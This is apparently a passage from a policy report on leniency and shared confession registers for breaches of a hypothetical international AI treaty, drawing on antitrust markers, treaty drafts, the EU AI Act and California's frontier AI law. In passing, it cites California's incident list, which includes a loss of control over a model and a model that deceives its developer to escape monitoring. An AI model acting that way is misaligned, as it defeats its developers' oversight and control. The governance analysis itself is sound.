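A single filing would be easier to introduce inside the EU than worldwide. Every national competition authority (NCA) has a leniency programme under common rules, the network already restricts how its members use leniency statements, and the Commission is an obvious clearinghouse. A one-stop marker would require less than the binding decisions the network has rejected, because an application to the Commission would only have to count as filed with every NCA at the same time and with the same scope.

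Under such a rule, Halden would have kept first place for tank linings in Poland and Greece. DHL, whose immunity in Brussels covered road transport by September 2007, would probably have been ahead of Schenker in Italy.

The NCAs would then need to know who had applied in Brussels before telling a new applicant that first place was free. The Commission could let them check a secure list of products, countries and dates without showing them the confessions. The rule would also have given Schenker less reason to provide its evidence. Cartels confined to two or three countries would need a further rule, because companies often report them only to NCAs.

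All this would require EU legislation, and the Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, the law that divides cases between it and the NCAs. It began evaluating the regulation in March 2022, consulted the public from 10 July to 2 October 2025 and held a workshop on policy options in December 2025. The Commission's web page on the reform, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, listed no proposal in April 2026 and did not mention leniency. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* lists parallel proceedings by different authorities among the problems behind the revision.

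In spring 2026 the Commission still expected to act in the third quarter of the year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. It is unclear whether it did. MLex reported a timetable in which the European Parliament would give its opinion in late 2026 and the member states would not agree on a text before 2027.

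## What AI treaty drafts and national AI laws say about reporting breaches

A one-stop marker for cartels would connect existing authorities, but no international AI authority exists. In late November 2026, no treaty limited the training of powerful AI systems, and no international body could check what companies or governments were training. Clauses on reporting breaches of an AI treaty exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners. The EU and California have their own reporting rules, but these serve other purposes.

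### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty commits governments to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use and regulate AI. It has no inspectors, and governments that join report on their progress to a conference of the parties.

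On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as one page long and not legally enforceable, though the signatories accept that its measures may later become law. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor. An auditor who finds that a company has broken its promises reports to that company's own directors.

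Four days earlier, the United States and China had ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would share. The channel links two governments, so it does not give companies a way to confess breaches.

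Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Shortly before the meeting, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

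### Three drafts of a treaty

The earliest of the three drafts, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), bans AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 computing operations. It commits governments to negotiate a treaty body in good faith but does not create one.

The second draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods. The draft creates a treaty body, the International Superintelligence Agency.

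The third draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that studies the same danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shares much of the second draft's wording but puts the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body coordinates the checks. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

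Suppose two invented companies, Corvane and Tessel, are based in different countries that have both joined such a treaty. Each hides 500 advanced AI chips, and they link the chips for a joint training run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 such chips would reach the 10^24 limit in about 12 days.

An engineer at Corvane who notices the extra chips and reports them is a whistleblower. She has done nothing wrong and mainly needs protection from retaliation. If Corvane's board reports the company's own part in the run, Corvane is a confessor and needs relief from the penalty for the breach. An engineer who helped set up the run and then reports it is both a whistleblower and a confessor.

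The table compares the reporting clauses of the three drafts.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a whistleblower can report | The treaty body or any member state | The coalition or any member state | The state where the breach takes place, or a trusted international agency |
| National channels | Must work with the treaty body's channel | Must work with the technical body's channel | One hotline for national leaders and a similar channel for AI developers |
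| Protection for whistleblowers | Detailed ban on retaliation, and asylum | The same | "Appropriate protections", which each state defines |
| Duty on companies to report breaches | None | None | Developers must share evidence of suspected breaches |
| Immunity for a company that confesses | None | None | None |
| Ranking of reports by time | None | None | None |

### What a whistleblower could expect

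The choice of where to report matters most to someone who distrusts her own government. Under *Article X* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, Corvane's engineer could report the run to the treaty body, anonymously if she wished, or to the government of any country in the treaty. Under Miotti's draft, someone who tells a third country does not count as a whistleblower. If her own government were behind the run, she could turn only to an international agency, which that draft leaves to later negotiations.

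Article X also forbids reprisals against whistleblowers, including dismissal, blacklisting, cancelled visas and imprisonment. It voids any contract that would stop them from reporting, and requires member states to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues use the same wording and explain that they wanted to improve on the nuclear inspection system, where the treaty doesn't protect informants from government retaliation.

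But two paragraphs of their Article X conflict. One allows the technical body to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. The other requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An employee who reports a hidden Chinese project cannot tell from the text whether China would learn her name. The version of the article in *If Anyone Builds It* does not require the body to pass on everything it receives.

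In both drafts, the Executive Council can respond to a report by ordering a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. If Anyone Builds It requires a majority of the Council to approve the inspection, while Scher and colleagues require consensus. With only the United States and China on the Council, either could block an inspection of its own territory.

The engineer who helped set up the run is in a weaker position than the one who only noticed it. Article X protects anyone who reports in good faith, without excluding people who took part, and lists "civil or criminal actions" among the forbidden reprisals. She could argue that this bars her prosecution. A prosecutor could answer that the charge is for the training run, not her report, and the text doesn't settle the point. American antitrust law avoids this argument because its individual leniency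 programme covers people who took part.

### What a company that confessed could expect

None of the drafts' reporting clauses offers immunity to a company that confesses or gives an earlier report any advantage over a later one. Article X protects "individuals", so Corvane could not claim to be a whistleblower itself.

Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* comes closest to creating a channel for self-reporting, and Scher and colleagues' draft closely matches it. Each country must have an agency that penalises banned research and a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries" of that kind. The country shares these reports with the treaty body. The clause suits a researcher who accidentally discovers a dangerous technique, but it does not exempt even that researcher from penalties. It doesn't fit Corvane's run, which was deliberate.

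Miotti's draft goes further by requiring civilian developers to share evidence of suspected breaches. Read literally, this includes their own breaches, so both Corvane and Tessel would have a duty to confess. Without immunity, they would have little reason to obey. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that confessed without immunity would pay 100, while one that stayed silent expected to pay 20. Corvane would be better off keeping quiet unless discovery was very likely or the penalty for hiding the breach was much larger than the penalty for the breach itself.

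A country could add leniency to its own law. Article IX requires penalties to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and leaves the legislation to each country, so a lower penalty for the first company to confess might be compatible with it. However, Tessel's country would not have to recognise Corvane's confession. If it did not, Corvane would be in the same position as Halden, the ship-coatings maker that has immunity in Brussels but faces prosecution in Washington.

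The treaty body in these drafts also punishes countries rather than companies. Under Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which under Article XII can include military strikes on AI hardware. A cartel member that confesses exposes itself and its partners. If Corvane confessed to the treaty body, it could also expose its country, which might prefer to deal with the matter quietly at home. Immunity from the treaty body would be worth little to Corvane if its own government punished it for the embarrassment.

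### Why the drafts rely on whistleblowers

The drafters had reasons to concentrate on individuals. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about secret projects run by governments. A company working on one cannot realistically confess to the government that ordered it, but an individual can still leak. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors looking for hidden chips, whatever the size of the cluster, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities, which can also use sales records and searches. They also expect whistleblowers to come forward, since governments would adopt such a treaty only if many people were already afraid of the technology.

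That expectation seems too optimistic for a run like Corvane's. A company hiding 500 chips needs far fewer people than a national project and can choose staff who don't share the fear. Paying people who report breaches could help, as it does in American antitrust enforcement, but Scher and colleagues leave payments out of their text. They note that governments might see rewards as paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

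Companies' confessions would be most valuable while inspectors had few other ways to find breaches. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of AI agreement countries could check, though it does not draft a treaty. It concludes that countries could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort.

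A race to confess would also be hardest to start in those early years. In Harrington's model of cartels, companies keep quiet if they know that the authority could never convict them without help. If the treaty body had no working inspections, Corvane would have little to fear except a confession by Tessel, and Tessel would have the same reason to stay silent. National intelligence agencies, which both of the longer drafts depend on, could change this because neither company would know what the agencies had found.

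In another setting, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes that a platform running many AI agents should spare the first agent to reveal collusion from penalties and give smaller benefits to later ones.

### Where companies and staff can already report

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that provide these models must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Their staff can contact the Office anonymously online. Scher and colleagues point out that the Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of it. Those protections come from a 2019 directive that requires safe reporting channels and forbids retaliation.

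The Act also gives companies a modest reason to confess. When a national authority sets a fine, it must consider how well the company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. A confession may therefore lower the fine, but the company cannot know beforehand by how much, and it gains no set advantage from reporting first. The first American leniency policy gave prosecutors similar discretion and attracted about one application a year.

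California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

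Neither system would clearly require Corvane to report its hidden run. Company reports under both cover incidents, and a company can break a limit on training without causing one. California's list covers events such as a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It does not cover a training run that hurts nobody and produces an obedient model. Staff protections are broader, because an employee may report a serious danger before any harm has occurred.

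The United States also lacks a nationwide version of these rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that for the new channel to work, the United States and China would each need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country.

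California law already allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following federal rules, if the federal government adopts rules at least as strict. The developer must first tell the Office that it intends to do so. One report could then satisfy both governments. No AI law or treaty draft described here offers a similar arrangement to a company that confesses a breach.

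## How a confession queue shared by a treaty body and national regulators could work

There is no AI treaty and no body to enforce one, so the designs in this section are based on analogy with antitrust. Governments have only begun to talk about a treaty body. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, but they don't mention confessions. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

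The designs assume that at least two companies took part in the breach. If a company acted alone, inspectors or its own staff could still expose it, but there would be no race because no partner could confess first.

### Four designs

- **Separate queues.** The treaty body and each national regulator rank companies by the time each received a filing, as antitrust authorities do now.
- **Main filing with short forms.** A company files in full with the treaty body and sends national regulators a short description. Each regulator ranks the company by when it receives that form, as in the EU's summary applications. A company may still file directly with a regulator.
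- **Shared register.** A company files with the treaty body or any regulator, and the filing goes into one register. Its time then counts with every authority for the breach it describes, as under a one-stop marker or the patent system. Each authority still makes its own decision on immunity.
- **Binding grant.** Only a filing with the treaty body counts. The treaty body decides on immunity, and every member state must honour its decision. The nearest antitrust idea comes from Budzinski, in *Lead Jurisdiction Concepts*, who considers letting a lead jurisdiction act as a one-stop shop for prosecuting international cartels.

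### One breach under each design

Corvane and Tessel, the invented companies that linked 1,000 hidden chips, have finished a training run above the treaty's limit. Corvane is based in Arvia and Tessel in Belmar. Engineers from both companies have also put a copy of the model on rented computers in a third country, Cadria, where it is still running. Corvane's lawyers know about the training run but not about the copy.

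Four authorities can penalise each company, and each penalty is worth €100 million. The regulators in Arvia and Belmar punish the training run, and Cadria's regulator punishes only the copy. The treaty body also punishes the training run, by barring the company from runs that need the body's approval. In Scher and colleagues' draft, these are runs between 10^22 and 10^24 computing operations. The treaty body's power over companies is an assumption, because the penalties in the draft treaties apply to countries.

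At 09:00 Corvane reports the training run to Arvia's regulator. Tessel's board expects its own regulator to suppress the report, so at 09:20 Tessel tells the treaty body about both the run and the copy. Each company then contacts the other authorities as fast as the design allows.

With separate queues, every filing must meet local rules. Corvane already employs lawyers in Belmar and files there at 10:00, half an hour before Tessel. Tessel files in Cadria at 11:00. With short forms, Tessel reaches all three regulators by 09:30 and is first in Belmar and Cadria but not in Arvia. On a shared register, Corvane's 09:00 entry makes it first everywhere for the training run, and Tessel is first only for the copy. Under a binding grant, Tessel is first for everything because Corvane confessed to an authority whose filing times don't count.

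Suppose the first company to confess to an authority qualifies for immunity there. If both companies had stayed silent, each authority would have had a 30% chance of catching them, and silence would have cost each company €120 million on average. After a confession, an authority has an 80% chance of punishing a company that lacks immunity, so a company pays an average of €80 million at each authority where it comes second. By the formula used earlier for antitrust authorities, confessing costs a company less than joint silence only if it is first at authorities that account for more than 62.5% of the total penalties.

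| Design | Arvia | Belmar | Treaty body | Cadria | Corvane expects to pay | Tessel expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | Corvane | Corvane | Tessel | Tessel | €160m | €160m |
| Main filing with short forms | Corvane | Tessel | Tessel | Tessel | €240m | €80m |
| Shared register | Corvane | Corvane | Corvane | Tessel | €80m | €240m |
| Binding grant | Tessel | Tessel | Tessel | Tessel | €320m | €0 |

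The country columns show which company has immunity. With separate queues, both companies confess and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Each might still confess for fear that the other will. If Corvane thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that Tessel will get in first everywhere, confessing costs Corvane less than keeping quiet, even if it can win immunity from only half the penalties.

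A discount for coming second would also help, but only if it exceeded 40%. If Corvane confesses to the treaty body and in Cadria to get the discount, the penalties there become certain, so it pays €200 million less the discount. A 40% discount would bring that down to €120 million. Antitrust discounts range from 10% to 50%, according to ICC.

The two companies' costs add up to €320 million under every design, because one company's first place is always the other's second. A company with only an even chance of being first therefore expects to pay the same under every design. The designs differ in how much a company gains by moving early. With separate queues, a company that is sure of being first at one authority, and has an even chance at the other three, expects to pay €120 million, the same as if it stayed silent. With a shared register, a company that is sure of being first and reports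 the whole breach expects to pay nothing. The same is true with a binding grant if the company goes to the right authority.

This matters most while inspections are weak. If the chance of discovery is 10% instead of 30%, the expected cost of silence is only €40 million, and a company must win immunity from more than 87.5% of the penalties to gain by confessing. In the table, only Tessel does so, under the binding grant. Corvane would have done so on the shared register if it had known about the copy.

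### Who keeps the clock

A dishonest clerk could do a lot of damage under a shared register. Suppose Corvane had called Arvia's regulator at 09:30. Tessel would be first for everything, and Corvane would expect to pay €320 million. If a clerk friendly to Corvane recorded the call as 09:00, Corvane would expect to pay €80 million.

Companies should therefore type their markers directly into the register, even when they reach it through a national regulator's website, and the software should record when each entry arrives. The treaty body could host the register, with copies in several member states so that nobody could change an entry unnoticed. With separate queues or short forms, a dishonest regulator can falsify only its own queue, but under a binding grant companies have to trust the treaty body, because it alone records arrival times.

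### What a marker should contain

A marker has to describe the breach well enough to show who reported it first, without revealing how to repeat it. *Time for a Global "One-Stop Shop" for Leniency Markers* (Taladay, 2012) borrows a list of details from the European network that would mostly work, and that is much the same as what a marker request to the European Commission must include. In an AI marker, a category from a fixed list, such as "training above the limit" or "running a banned model", could replace the product. The company would also say whether anything dangerous is still running, and where, but would leave out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, training methods and security flaws.

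Such short entries would cause arguments about what they cover. "Training above the limit, Arvia and Belmar" could mean one run or three, and a company might later stretch the words to cover a breach it learned about from a rival's confession. DHL and the Italian authority spent years on a dispute of this kind.

A sealed description would help. Corvane writes a fuller account at 09:00 and keeps it, while the register stores only its fingerprint, a short string of characters that software computes from the document and that changes if the document does. In a dispute, Corvane produces the account, and a matching fingerprint proves that the text has not changed since 09:00. The register must accept only one fingerprint per marker, because otherwise a company could file several versions of its story and later produce whichever suited it.

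Somebody has to read the account and settle the dispute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an international judge, accepted by the host country, approve search warrants. The same judge could compare sealed accounts without showing them to any government.

Companies might also confess to a small breach to protect a large one. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) found that cartel members might do this by confessing to collusion on minor products. Corvane, for example, might admit to a few undeclared chips and hope that inspectors would leave it alone. To prevent this, the sealed account should list every breach the company knows of, and a company that conceals one should lose its immunity for the rest.

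### Deadlines when the danger is still there

Taladay thought companies would need at least 30 to 45 days to perfect a one-stop marker. The 1,000 linked chips reach the treaty's limit in about 12 days, so they could complete two more forbidden runs in 30 days.

The marker should therefore come with two deadlines. The company would have 24 hours to end the danger, or to give the authorities what they need to end it, and 30 days to supply the evidence. The first deadline matches the time that the draft in If Anyone Builds It gives a country to open a suspected site to inspectors. Corvane would have to disconnect its chips at once. Tessel would have to shut down the copy in Cadria or, if it could not, hand over the copy's location and passwords. A company that missed the first deadline would lose its place, and the next company would move up. The European Commission does not move companies up,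 but here the authorities may urgently need another company's help.

American antitrust prosecutors sometimes want a company to keep attending cartel meetings so that it can record the others. That delay may be acceptable when the harm is another month of high prices, but not when a dangerous model keeps running. However, disconnecting the chips also warns the partner. If Tessel had not confessed, it might have reacted by moving the copy out of Cadria. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* lets officials watch a suspected site during the 24 hours and search people and vehicles that leave. That would help if someone tried to remove chips, but not if someone sent the model over the internet.

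The evidence may be sensitive. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states have jointly checked and that can run calculations on confidential files. If one existed, inspectors could feed in Corvane's training records and learn only the total number of operations. Until one exists, they would have to read the records.

### Who sees the filing, and what happens to staff

When most regulators receive a new marker, they need the shared register to show only whether someone else is already first for that category, in those countries and on those dates. They don't need the name. Cadria's regulator also needs the location of the copy immediately, because only Cadria can send the police there. A few officials at the treaty body would see the names. Scher and colleagues' draft would have to change to allow these limits on access, since it gives the United States and China all the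 information the technical body receives.

The Corvane engineer who helped place the copy risks prosecution in Cadria under every design, because Tessel is always first there. That may be why Corvane's lawyers had not heard about the copy. A rule modelled on Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive would guarantee protection only to the staff of the company with immunity. A wider rule would be better here. It would protect from prosecution anyone who tells the truth to the company's lawyers or an authority before an investigator approaches them, even if their employer comes second. Some guilty engineers at Corvane would go free, but Corvane could have reported the copy twenty minutes before Tessel did.

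An employee's own report also shouldn't use up the company's place in the queue, as it can under American antitrust rules, because companies would then have a reason to keep their engineers away from inspectors. Rewards for whistleblowers can supplement the queue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who planned the breach should not qualify for rewards.

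Staff who report a breach may have more to fear from their government than from their employer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees, reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance, and interviews with international inspectors in neutral places. It estimates that governments could set these up in under a year.

| | Separate queues | Main filing with short forms | Shared register | Binding grant |
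|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the clock | Each authority | Treaty body for the main filing, each regulator for its own form | The register, automatically | Treaty body |
| What the marker contains | Each authority's own list, ideally the same categories | Full account to the treaty body, categories to regulators | Categories and the fingerprint of a sealed account | Categories at first, full account to the treaty body later |
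| Time to stop the danger | 24 hours, but only authorities that have a filing know about it | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Time for evidence | Each authority sets its own | 30 days at the treaty body, and regulators wait for it | 30 days everywhere | 30 days at the treaty body |
| Who sees the filing | The authority that receives it | Treaty body in full, regulators in brief | A few treaty officials see names, and the state with the hazard sees the location | Treaty body |
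| Staff | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides, after publishing its rule | The grant covers them only if national law has made it binding on prosecutors |

### A state that protects its own company

An antitrust authority usually wants to catch a cartel, because the cartel overcharges the country's own citizens. But a government may see a secret training run as a lead over its rivals. Arvia might therefore ignore Corvane's confession, or give it immunity without asking for evidence.

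A shared register makes a confession harder to ignore, because other authorities can see that an entry exists. Neither it nor any of the other designs can make Arvia punish anyone. But a company can still have a reason to confess first when one government is friendly to it. If Arvia would never punish Corvane, the company faces only €300 million in possible penalties. Staying silent then costs it €90 million on average, while confessing on the shared register still costs it €80 million, from Cadria, so confessing is slightly better. With separate queues, confessing would cost it €160 million.

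Separate queues are also the easiest design for a government to abuse. Tessel's board went to the treaty body because it distrusted Belmar's regulator. A less courageous company would have gone to the regulator and heard nothing more. Short forms and the binding grant avoid this problem because the treaty body receives the main filing. None of the designs helps if the government ordered the run, because the company is then unlikely to confess.

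### When reporting abroad is a crime

Arvia might treat a confession to the treaty body as a breach of state secrecy. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* voids contracts that stop people from reporting, but not secrecy laws, and its whistleblower protections do not cover companies. Corvane's directors might refuse to file abroad if they could go to prison for it. American and European antitrust law offers little guidance, since no government is likely to treat the price of ship coatings as a state secret.

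The treaty could list the items in a marker and require every member state to let companies disclose them. This is a smaller request than exempting everything a company might say, and a government that refused it would be signaling that it wanted to block reports. The shared register works best where a state restricts disclosure abroad, because Corvane can file at home and only the categories cross the border. With separate queues, Corvane could also file only at home, but it would lose its place in all the others. Short forms and the binding grant are the most vulnerable to these restrictions, because both require a full account to leave the country.

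### Filings as intelligence

Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state becomes less secure by showing that it is complying. A confession is worse in one respect, because it reveals which companies can carry out a large run in secret, and roughly how. Antitrust authorities also guard trade secrets, but governments don't usually treat secrets such as foreign companies' price lists as military intelligence.

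A rival could also use the queue to attack. Belmar might order Tessel to file a false marker that led inspectors to a harmless but sensitive data centre in Arvia. If Anyone Builds It's draft would require a majority of the Executive Council to approve the inspection, and each country would face at most 20 a year. Filing a false marker also harms the company, since it has to admit to a breach of its own. That gives some protection, though a government could promise to compensate the company.

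Separate queues leak least, because nothing crosses a border unless the company sends it. The shared register leaks almost as little if it holds only categories and fingerprints. It would share a company's place in the queue but not its confession, which also avoids the problem in Choi and Gerlach's model, where companies kept quiet when weak authorities shared confessions. The binding grant is most exposed to leaks, because the treaty body would hold every company's full confession and a single spy there could copy them all. The treaty body shouldn't do any spying itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that authorising an international agency to spy would expose states to new risks, whereas national spying is already normal.

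### Immunity for a grave danger

The harm from a cartel is financial, so a company with immunity can still compensate its victims. A breach of an AI treaty could cause deaths, which nobody can repay, and many people would find it wrong for the company responsible to escape punishment by being first to report. Immunity could also make a breach profitable. A company that confesses to a cartel gives up the cartel's future profits, but a company that confesses to a training run keeps what it has learned. If that knowledge is worth €100 million to Corvane, and Corvane is sure of being the first to give a full account on a shared register, it can break the treaty, confess the next day and come out €100 million ahead.

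So immunity should spare a company the penalty but not let it keep what it gained from the breach. Corvane would have to delete the model, give up its hidden chips and stay out of similar work for some years. This would remove much of the gain, but its engineers would still remember what they learned, which is an unavoidable limit of any treaty that relies on immunity.

The moral objection is harder to answer, because refusing immunity for the worst breaches would discourage confessions where they matter most. One compromise is to end immunity once the harm occurs. Tessel would keep its immunity if it reported the copy while it was still harmless. If it waited until the copy had shut down a hospital, it could get a reduced penalty for cooperating, but not immunity. This would give companies a reason to report early even when they had no rival to beat. It would work badly where a company didn't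 understand the danger, which may be common with new models.

All four designs could include such a rule, but they would handle mistakes differently. If the treaty body wrongly granted immunity under a binding grant, the company would escape punishment everywhere. Under the other designs, another state could still punish it, so companies couldn't be sure of their immunity. A binding grant attracts confessions because it gives them that certainty.

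### Only states can promise not to prosecute

A treaty body has no prosecutors, so its promise not to prosecute an engineer has no effect unless a state has agreed to be bound by it. A grant of immunity that binds every member state would work only if each state had first changed its criminal law, and some might be unable to. Even in the EU, where countries share a court and decades of law, Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive lets member states give less than full protection if their basic legal principles require it. The bank UBS also found that immunity from one part of a government does not necessarily bind another.

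States can partly solve this by passing laws in advance that promise not to charge staff of the company with first place on the register, so long as those staff cooperate. The register could list the states that have made this promise. Corvane's lawyers could then see before filing that Arvia and Cadria had promised and Belmar had not, and leave Belmar out when estimating what confessing would save. The same laws could work with separate queues and short forms, but staff would then be protected only in states where their employer was first in the queue.

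Taken together, these objections weigh least against the shared register, mainly because it requires states to give up so little. States might later add part of the binding grant to it by agreeing to be bound by the treaty body's decisions on fines for companies, where a mistake costs money, while keeping criminal cases for their own courts.
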